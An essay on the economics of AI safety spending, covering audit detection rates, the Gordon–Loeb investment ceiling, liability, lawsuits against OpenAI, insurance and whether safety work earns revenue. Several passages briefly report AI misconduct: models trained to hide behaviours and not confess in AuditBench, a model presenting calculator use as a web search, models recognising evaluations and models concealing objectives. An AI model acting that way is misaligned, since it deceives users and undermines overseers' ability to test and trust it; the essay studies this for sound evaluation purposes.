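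Skilled attackers can achieve a high detection rate with far fewer attempts. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a team that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a model, that is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark for a one-in-1,000 fault. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team writes, because each attempt builds on the last.

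### Estimating the detection rate

A company can measure a detection rate directly by planting faults in a model and counting how many its testers find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

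The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used another AI system to write varied passages of text for the model to continue. In the invented company's calculation, testing first is worth $13 million at a detection rate of 35.5 percent and $40 million at 58 percent, both less than the $60 million from releasing now. For a model with downloadable weights, either rate is high enough to justify a cheap test.

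A three-month test by specialists should do better than this agent, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues knew that every model had something to find. Their results are most useful for showing how much the agent's success rate depends on the fault. With its best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, but did much worse on models trained on example conversations.

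Different tests also miss different faults, which is a reason to combine them. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it did slightly worse overall, but it recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 when it could only chat. Two tests that each catch 58 percent of faults would together catch 82 percent if their misses were unrelated, which is enough for the invented company to test before release. If both tend to miss the same faults, the second adds much less.

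An average detection rate can mislead if the test is worst at finding the most expensive faults. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities (2024)* therefore treats the rate as varying with the level of danger tested for. Suppose the invented company's 10 percent risk consists of an 8 percent chance of a $300 million accident and a 2 percent chance of a $4.8 billion one. The expected liability is still $120 million. If the test catches 95 percent of the cheaper faults and 20 percent of the expensive ones, it still catches 80 percent of faults overall. But it avoids only $42 million of expected liability instead of $96 million, and testing first is worth $12 million. The company should estimate λ, β and L separately for each kind of fault and add up the results.

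False alarms also reduce the value of a test. If the company abandoned every model that failed, a false alarm rate of about 7 percent would eliminate the $6 million advantage. In practice, the company would probably investigate first, so a false alarm would delay the product further rather than end it.

### When tests do not resemble real use

Even a large number of independent trials can differ from what users do. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Because the real conversations were mostly ordinary use, the comparison does not show whether the tests resemble actual attacks. Still, it means the 3 ÷ n bound applies to the kind of request the testers wrote, and a company needs some other reason to extend it to what its customers ask.

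*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They counted how often the new model misbehaved and compared that rate with the rate after release. Across three releases, their forecasts differed from the actual rates by a factor of 1.75 on average.

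Some of their forecasts were much worse. They expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model, although they did better on most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The method can also miss rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

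Recent models also show signs of recognising evaluations, so their behaviour in a test may be better than their behaviour in use.

The invented company might know only that its test would catch between 60 and 90 percent of faults. Testing first would then be worth between $42 million and $78 million, and releasing now would be worth $60 million, the middle of that range. The company would need a better estimate of the detection rate before it could use the formula to decide. If it planned to publish the weights, it wouldn't need a better estimate, because testing first is the better choice at any detection rate between 60 and 90 percent.

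## How much spending the avoided losses justify

A company can buy most safety work in almost any amount, unlike a pre-release test, which it either runs or skips. It can train a model on 10,000 examples of requests the model should refuse or on a million, and it can employ two people or 200 to watch for misuse after release. Much of this work need not delay the launch. The company has to decide at what point another dollar of safety work brings less than a dollar of benefit.

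### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, answered this question for a company that spends money to make a break-in to its computers less likely. Their reasoning carries over to AI accidents. Let *z* be safety spending and S(z) the chance of an accident that remains after it. With no spending, that chance is λ. An accident costs the company L, so it should choose *z* to minimise

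**total cost = S(z) × L + z**

One more dollar of spending adds a dollar to the second term and takes −S′(z) × L off the first, where S′ is the slope of the risk curve (a negative number, because spending lowers the risk). The company should continue as long as the saving is more than a dollar, and stop at the amount z\* where

**−S′(z\*) × L = 1**

Gordon and Loeb assume diminishing returns. The first dollars reduce the risk most, later ones reduce it less, and no amount removes it completely. They then study two families of curves with this property:

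**S(z) = λ ÷ (1 + az)ᵇ**

**S(z) = λ^(1 + az)**

The constants *a* and *b* describe how well the spending works, and *b* is at least one. For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The invented company has a 10 percent chance of a $1.2 billion accident, so its expected loss is $120 million and the best amount to spend is at most about $44 million.

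The second family shows where 1/e comes from. For any given starting risk, each extra million dollars cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, so the curve can be written as S(z) = λe^(−z/m), where *m* is the spending that cuts the risk to 37 percent of its starting level. The slope of this curve is −S(z) ÷ m. Putting it into the stopping condition gives S(z\*) × L = m, which means that the company should stop when its remaining expected loss has fallen to *m*. The spending needed to get there is

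**z\* = m × ln(λL ÷ m)**

This spending, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x) ÷ x, where x = λL ÷ m. The share peaks at 1/e when x = e. The invented company would therefore spend the full $44 million only if halving its risk cost about $31 million.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best amount to spend | Chance of an accident that remains | Spending plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
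| $5 million | $20 million | 0.6% | $27 million |
| $15 million | $37 million | 1.8% | $59 million |
| $31 million | $44 million | 3.7% | $89 million |
| $60 million | $28 million | 7.2% | $115 million |
| $90 million | nothing | 10% | $120 million |

A company may therefore spend little on safety either because the work is cheap or because it costs more than it saves. If each halving of the risk costs $5 million, the company needs only $20 million to become very safe. If each halving costs $90 million, the company spends nothing and its risk stays the same.

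In the first family, each dollar cuts the remaining risk by a smaller percentage than the one before, so the best amount to spend is lower. With *b* equal to one, that amount never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, or $30 million here. Tsoy uses a curve of this kind for AI, with the amount of safety training data in place of dollars, because machine-learning researchers have found that errors tend to fall this way as data grows. That finding is some evidence that the first family fits everyday errors such as bad advice.

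Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable asset is not always the one to protect. In one example from the second family, with $400,000 at stake, spending pays only if the chance of a break-in is between about 10 and 70 percent. Above that range, protection costs too much for what it achieves, as when a firm tries to keep a planned business sale secret after many outsiders have heard of it. Refusal training may be a similar case for an AI company that publishes a model's weights, since users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

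### Exceptions to the 37 percent ceiling

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to the whole budget for controlling AI agents and concludes that a company spending more than about a third of its expected harm is "over-insuring". The mathematics does not support a rule that general. Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling for two families of curves and left open whether it held for others. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended it to a large class of curves, but there are exceptions.

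Gordon and Loeb's ceiling holds if the percentage of remaining risk that each extra dollar removes stays the same or shrinks as spending rises. It can fail if that percentage grows, which happens when enough money would eliminate the risk. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases of this kind that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but justify spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. After relaxing a condition on how smooth the curve relating risk to spending must be, Willemson got arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

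In a simplified case, suppose the invented company's risk comes from a single known flaw. Removing the flaw takes $100 million, and each dollar spent removes an equal part of the original risk. The company should spend the whole $100 million, or 83 percent of its $120 million expected loss, because each dollar avoids $1.20 of expected loss.

Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. On some of Hausken's curves, early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more. A monitoring system might work like this if attackers can move to whichever product it does not yet cover. If a company expects to lose $120 million from accidents, and complete coverage would prevent 80 percent of them for $70 million, the company should pay for it. It would spend 58 percent of the expected loss to avoid $96 million of it.

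Start-up costs can also raise justified spending above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. They assume the company already has some security staff and is deciding how much to add. If the invented company had to spend $10 million to set up a safety team before the team could reduce any risk, its highest justified budget would rise from $44 million to $54 million.

The ceiling is also less reliable for deliberate misuse than for accidents, because people who misuse a model respond to its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models attackers who choose how much effort to put in, and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends.

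Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses. They assume a company that cares only about its average result, which is unrealistic when one loss could destroy it. For ordinary losses, $44 million is still a useful starting point. A safety team that asks for $70 million should be able to name what the model leaves out that justifies the higher figure, such as a start-up cost, a threshold or an adaptive attacker.

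### Lawsuits

All of these amounts depend on the assumed $1.2 billion liability. A real company would have to estimate its liability from the losses accidents have caused similar companies, but AI companies have only recently begun to face large legal claims.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Iowa's suit alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so OpenAI faces many of the same claims in nine state courts.

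Private plaintiffs are suing too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits that week for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them, after a dozen earlier ones. A mother and her two children also filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

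The states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI did not keep its promise to give more of its computing power to safety research. A broken safety promise can therefore add to a company's legal risk even if the missing research would not have prevented any of the harm. Chakravorti notes a related warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Such legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less and say less about the dangers they find.

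Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values. An order like that could cost far more than a fine, because it could delay products unrelated to the original harm.

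Meta's August 2026 settlement over children's safety on social media gives some idea of how large such claims can become. Levy puts it at $18 billion, while Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives $16.7 billion. Both amounts exceed OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. But Meta's settlement covered claims by nearly every state and followed years of litigation over a different kind of product, so it is a poor forecast of what OpenAI will pay.

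The investment case for extra safety work should count only the losses that the work would prevent, even if the company can forecast its total losses well, because careful companies get sued too. If a company has a 20 percent chance of a $5 billion settlement, and better protection for teenagers would cut that to 15 percent, the protection reduces the expected loss by $250 million, from $1 billion to $750 million.

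### Fines, withdrawals and share prices

Fines are easier to bound because the law often sets a maximum. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $390 million.

A company that runs a faulty model on its own servers can withdraw it at little direct cost, whereas a maker of medical devices may have to retrieve them from hospitals. Most of the cost of withdrawing the model is lost sales. If the invented company withdraws its model after one period, it gives up the second period's $100 million profit. The formulas in the previous section already leave out that profit when the model is faulty, so adding it to L would count it twice.

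For a company listed on a stock exchange, researchers can try to measure all the losses at once with an *event study*. They estimate how the share price would have moved on the day of an incident from its usual relationship with the whole market, and subtract that from what happened:

**abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

If a $500 billion company's shares fall 3 percent on a day when they would normally have fallen 1 percent, the researchers attribute the extra 2 percentage points, or about $10 billion, to the incident.

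Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot showed a wrong answer about a space telescope. The error harmed almost nobody. Microsoft had just presented a chatbot for its rival search engine, and investors were probably reacting to the chance that Google would lose its lead in search. A single case like this isn't enough to tell how much of a loss came from the fault and how much from bad news about competition.

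Computer break-ins have a longer record than AI incidents, with enough cases to average out some of the unrelated news that moves share prices. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2003) found a clear fall in market value when a breach exposed confidential information, but no significant fall for other breaches. If AI incidents are similar, a leak of users' conversations might cost a company a lot, while an embarrassing answer might cost it almost nothing. This is a guess from a neighbouring field, and an AI company would need better evidence before using the 2.1 percent figure in a forecast.

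A fall in the share price already reflects what investors expect the company to lose through lawsuits, fines and departing customers. An investment case can use either the share-price estimate or the sum of the separate losses, but using both would count the same losses twice.

### Insurance

Insurance can weaken a company's reason to spend on safety by replacing an uncertain loss with a regular premium. Suppose the invented company insures $1 billion of its $1.2 billion liability, and the insurer charges the same premium however careful the company is. An accident now costs the company only $200 million beyond the premium. Its expected loss falls from $120 million to $20 million, and its Gordon–Loeb ceiling on safety spending falls from $44 million to about $7 million.

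An insurer can restore the incentive by charging safer companies less. At a 10 percent risk, $1 billion of cover has an expected cost of $100 million, so an insurer that saw the risk halve could cut the premium by $50 million. This requires measuring the risk, which may become harder. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its own ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline", and that the company links this to models that have become better at concealing their objectives.

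The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the AI company with the whole loss, which restores its incentive to prevent accidents if it has enough money to pay. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to pay for the largest accidents. The uninsured part of those losses would also fall on the AI company first, and then on the victims if the company could not pay.

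### Companies that cannot pay

A company has too little reason to prevent an accident that would do more harm than its assets could pay for, because its owners don't pay for the excess. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this incentive in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the invented company has no insurance and its assets, including the value of its future business, are worth $300 million. A $1.2 billion liability would then cost its owners $300 million, and their expected loss would fall from $120 million to $30 million. If halving the risk costs $15 million, the best amount for them to spend falls from $37 million to $7 million. The three-month test also stops being worthwhile for them. When the company can pay in full, testing first is worth $66 million to the owners and releasing now is worth $60 million. When it has only $300 million in assets, testing first is worth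 $84 million to them and releasing now is worth $150 million.

Owners who want to protect a profitable business may still spend more than the expected loss, since bankruptcy would end all their future profits. But that motive stops growing once the loss is large enough to bankrupt the company. A $1.2 billion accident and a $120 billion accident would cost these owners the same $300 million, so they have no financial reason to work harder to prevent the second.

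Futurism reported that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Those lawsuits may have contributed to its failure, but start-ups can run out of money for many other reasons. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors.

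### How much liability would be right for society

Even a company with unlimited money would not make the best choice for society if it paid too small a share of the harm, or too large a share. Solved for the liability, the timing condition of Choi and colleagues gives the amount that a company with no rivals should have to pay:

**L = D ÷ (1 + C)**

The formula comes from comparing society's gains with the company's. Each dollar of profit from a safe model brings society 1 + C dollars, because consumers gain C, and each accident does total harm D. Dividing society's gains and losses by 1 + C doesn't change whether releasing or testing is better for society, and it makes society's calculation the same as the company's, except that D ÷ (1 + C) replaces L.

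A company that had to pay for all of the harm but received only part of the benefit would wait too long to release its product, or never release it. The right amount of liability is therefore lower than the total harm whenever consumers benefit.

In the earlier example of a $3 billion accident with C equal to one, the invented company's liability should be $1.5 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Testing first would then be worth $30 million more to the company than releasing now, up from $6 million. But society would gain $60 million from testing, so the company would refuse to pay for a $40 million test that society should want. Choi and colleagues treat testing as free, so their condition gives the company the right incentive on when to release but not on whether to pay for expensive tests.

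The main practical objection is that a court would have to know both D and C. Consumer benefits are hard to measure for a chatbot that many people use without paying, and some harms never reach a court. Chakravorti's examples include a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. The condition also requires a company that can pay. If an accident would do $100 billion of harm and C is one, the right liability is $50 billion, but this would affect a company with $300 million no more than a $300 million liability would.

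### What society should spend on the largest risks

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent an accident that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that the United States as a whole should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone (Gilson, 2026). That is about 24 times OpenAI's revenue in 2025, so it makes sense only as a national budget. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could help pay for safety research.

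Jones started from the roughly $10 million that the US government generally assigns to preventing one death when it sets safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $86,000. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about how large the risk is, how soon it might arrive and how much the spending would reduce it. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, where the risk was negligible or the spending did not work, and exceeded 20 percent in some others.

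The estimate can hold even if the chance of disaster is low. If about 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, spending $310 billion is justified if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 11,000. Whether the money would achieve even that is less certain, because nobody has data on what $310 billion of safety research would do, and a field with few trained researchers might waste much of a sudden increase. The $10 million figure also may not apply to the death of a whole population, since economists usually infer such values from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay people want for a slightly more dangerous job.

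Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic to slow a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those infected. This shows that a country will accept large costs to prevent deaths, but not that it gave up the right amount.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, took a different approach in March 2026. Its researchers used *break-even analysis* to examine whether a $10 billion national programme of research on trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The method avoids having to predict what a programme will achieve. It works out the smallest effect that would cover the cost. In its simplest form,

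**smallest worthwhile reduction in risk = cost of the programme ÷ loss from a disaster**

For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $31 trillion, about a year of American output, the programme needs to lower the probability by only 0.03 percentage points. If the loss is every American life, valued at Jones's figure, a reduction of three in a million is enough.

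Thresholds like these are most informative when they are high, because a programme that would have to remove half of all AI risk to pay for itself is probably a bad investment. A very low threshold is less informative because, if the loss is large enough, almost any project has one, including projects that would achieve nothing and many competing uses of the same $10 billion. To choose between them, a government needs evidence of how much each would reduce the risk.

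## Whether safety work brings in revenue

Safety work can also pay for itself through sales, which appear in the investment inequality as revenue gained. It may improve the product, persuade business customers to pay more because they expect fewer accidents, or give the company a reputation that attracts buyers.

Small effects on sales can settle a close decision. Before the cost of the test, the invented company expects to earn $6 million more by testing first than by releasing now. Suppose a clean result would raise its second-period profit by 5 percent, or $5 million. The model has a 90 percent chance of being safe and earning that money, so the expected advantage of testing grows to $10.5 million. If the safeguards that engineers add after the test instead drive away 7 percent of sales, the original $6 million advantage disappears.

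### Safety research that improves the product

OpenAI's GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but poor at following requests. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They called the resulting model InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the rankings and used it to score GPT-3's answers.

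Reviewers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks meant to be answered only from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training, although that figure leaves out the contractors' pay.

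The training also made the model worse at some things, including translation and certain tests of reading comprehension. Researchers call performance lost to safety training an *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), found that similar training hurt small models but slightly improved large ones.

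Safeguards added after training can also make a model less useful to customers. When Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it added controls that pass suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*). A customer whose harmless request sets off the controls gets the older model's answer.

InstructGPT is good evidence that one kind of safety research can produce something people want to buy. During training, the contractors gave most weight to whether an answer helped the user, so the 85 percent preference rate mainly shows that people like a model that does what they ask. A method for detecting a model's concealed aims doesn't have the same appeal for users who want help with everyday tasks such as spreadsheets.

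In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with the tests researchers use to measure safety. They ran dozens of models through standard tests of ability, combined the results into one ability score for each model, and checked how closely scores on safety tests correlated with it. On many safety tests, including one of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, more capable models did better almost automatically. On others the correlation was weak, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general progress in ability as progress in safety.

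A model that makes fewer mistakes because it is more capable may be safer in that respect. But the company would have built that model anyway, so it should not credit the improvement to safety spending. Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 74. If the new model would be expected to score 70 based on its general ability, the company can credit 4 of the 14 points to safety work.

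A safety team that wants to justify itself by revenue is in an awkward position. The projects with the strongest case for increasing sales are often those that improve the model in general, and the product team might well have paid for them anyway.

### What business customers have reason to pay for

Customers may also pay for safety because accidents cost them money. Tsoy models this using competing travel agencies that all use one developer's chatbot. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add training on its own data before competing for bookings.

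Suppose doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents per booking. An agency that does at least some of its own training then stops when its total useful data reaches

**data = √(A × b ÷ c)**

Here *b* is the accident cost per booking with one unit of data, *c* is the price of another unit, and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its cost per booking rises by a dollar.

Competition affects *A* in two ways. An agency with lower costs can offer more bookings and take customers from its rivals, so it gains more from safety than the industry does as a whole. This makes agencies spend more than they would if they decided together to maximise their combined profit. But each additional rival leaves every agency with fewer bookings, and so with less to gain from making each one safer.

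The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical).

| Number of agencies | Safety data per agency, with two agencies as 100 | Compared with the best amount for the industry's profit | Compared with the best amount for the industry and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 29% more | 6% less |
| 5 | 80 | 91% more | 9% more |
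| 10 | 62 | 165% more | 17% more |

The last column counts what customers gain from cheaper and more plentiful bookings, but not the harm that accidents do to them. Including that harm would usually raise the best amount to spend, so ten agencies that appear to spend 17 percent too much may be spending too little.

The developer has less incentive to pay for extra training than the agencies do. If the training would save ten agencies $1 million each and cost the developer $6 million, the industry would gain $4 million. But a developer that can bargain for only half of the savings gets $5 million and loses $1 million. The agencies would be better off sharing the cost, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has decided how much training to do.

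In one version of Tsoy's model, the developer gets half of the gain, its data becomes less useful to the agencies as the amount grows, and it does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The shortfall is larger when the developer charges by the token than when it charges a flat subscription, because a token fee raises the cost of every booking and sends some customers to rival agencies. With five agencies, each dollar of fee income above the developer's running costs reduces an agency's profit by $1.41, and the developer's training falls to about an eighth of the best amount.

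The chatbot is not always less safe when the developer leaves out some safety training. As long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up the exact difference. This is wasteful, because five companies each pay for work that one could have done for all of them. Total safety falls short only when the developer should have done so much that the agencies needed to add nothing.

Making the developer pay for accidents would not necessarily help either. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover it and nobody does more training than before. New liability, which the lawsuits against OpenAI could create, can increase safety spending but also makes the whole business less profitable.

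The model is theoretical, and Tsoy does not test it against real contracts. It also assumes that agencies know how safe the chatbot is, but real customers often cannot tell. An agency has no reason to pay extra for a safer chatbot if it cannot tell which one is safer, so validation could earn money by providing that information. The model also leaves out catastrophes. An agency would have little reason to pay the developer to prevent them, since most of the victims would have no connection to the agency.

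### What buyers say and what they bid

Surveys of business buyers give mixed results, and the companies that publish them often have a commercial interest in the findings. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). Asked why they had moved to a new model, 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price and 42 percent performance. Differences that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The answer "security and safety" also combines protecting the customer's data with preventing harmful behaviour, and Menlo benefits as an Anthropic investor if people believe that either one attracts buyers.

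In the first half of 2026, the analyst firm Futurum Group asked 820 decision makers how they measure whether AI has succeeded. The most common answers were productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent), according to the firm's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Futurum sells research and advice to technology companies, so it is not a disinterested source either. The question also covered results rather than requirements, and a bank that buys AI to save money may still reject any system that leaks its customers' records.

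Trust seems to affect whether individual users would pay for AI more than it affects the amount they would pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. The median monthly amount ranged from $2 for mental health and emotional support to $8.99 for help at work. For each one-unit increase in trust, the odds that a person would pay anything per month were 1.52 times as high, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to about 60 percent. Among people who were willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict the amount.

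If that holds for real purchases, a developer that earns more trust should expect to gain subscribers but not to charge a higher price. However, these were stated intentions, and people may trust AI because they have found it useful, in which case the result is weak evidence about safety.

Experiments with bids are more convincing because participants have something to lose. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to what the label was theoretically worth to them, and people who used personalised AI tended to bid more than that. The study suggests providers could have strong incentives to invest in data security. It also notes that the guarantee removed all uncertainty, which many real labels cannot do. A clean result from the invented company's test, for example, still leaves a 2.2 percent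 chance of a fault.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a standard method to get honest bids for an AI tool. Participants bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if they completed a task. The researchers then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price instead of their bid, so people did best by bidding exactly what the tool was worth to them. However, the study concerns errors in the tool's work, which are as much a matter of quality as of safety.

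None of these surveys and experiments separates the value of safety from the value of a better model. To separate them, researchers would have to offer buyers two equally capable versions of one model that differed only in safety, or in the evidence for it. A developer could do this by showing an independent safety audit to a random half of the companies considering a contract. If 5 percent normally sign, the developer would need roughly 8,000 companies in each half to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent. Start-ups usually have too few potential customers for such a test, though a large developer could run it.

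### Reputation and lost customers

Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company since its founding and sells mainly to businesses, so its sales are the most obvious place to look for a reputation effect. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because businesses "value trust and reliability". That is plausible, but reliability is also part of ordinary product quality, and Amodei has an incentive to describe the company's mission as good for sales.

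In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors more about how safety could lose it business. It warns that any safety controversy, real or perceived, "could prove significantly damaging to our business", as Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. It also warns that regulators may use its disclosures to demand more of it than of less open rivals, and that the rules it campaigns for could slow its growth. Lansing argues that this candour is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how likely these outcomes are.

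Anthropic has already lost a customer because of one of those risks. Its contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26. Five days later Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump also said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

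Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

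The direct loss is modest for a company of Anthropic's size. The Pentagon contract it won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The indirect loss could be larger, because the exclusion also covers contractors' work on the department's systems. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead other customers to delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. These losses result from refusing certain uses, however, so they can't be used to estimate what a company would lose by testing its models more thoroughly.

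Private customers have objected to a different safeguard. In June 2026, Anthropic began to record how customers used Fable and keep the records for 30 days. It explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some misuse, such as attacks using customers' stolen login details, is hard to detect without monitoring. Many companies did not want an outside supplier to hold their secrets for any length of time.

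Several companies restricted their use of Fable, according to Li (2026), in *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Palantir, which supplies data software to governments and companies, stopped offering Fable to its own customers and obtained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on terms that ruled out data retention. Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own models to monitor its supply chain. A large American utility dropped a plan to test Fable on core power systems but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources.

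Anthropic then redesigned the safeguard with more than 100 customers so that the records would stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. It let eligible customers avoid data retention until the new system was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by late November. The episode shows that customers who care a great deal about security may still reject a safety measure if it protects other people but reduces their own privacy. It also shows that an engineering change can recover some of the lost sales. The investment case should then include both the cost of that change and the revenue lost before it arrives.

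It is hard to tell how much revenue Anthropic lost because of the 30-day data rule. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He mentions the rule as one reason, but also that users disliked several recent Claude models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that demand may dip in summer. If buyers left mainly because a rival's model was better, Anthropic's reputation for safety was not enough to keep them. It is also hard to tell whether businesses chose Claude during Anthropic's earlier growth because they trusted it or because it wrote good code.

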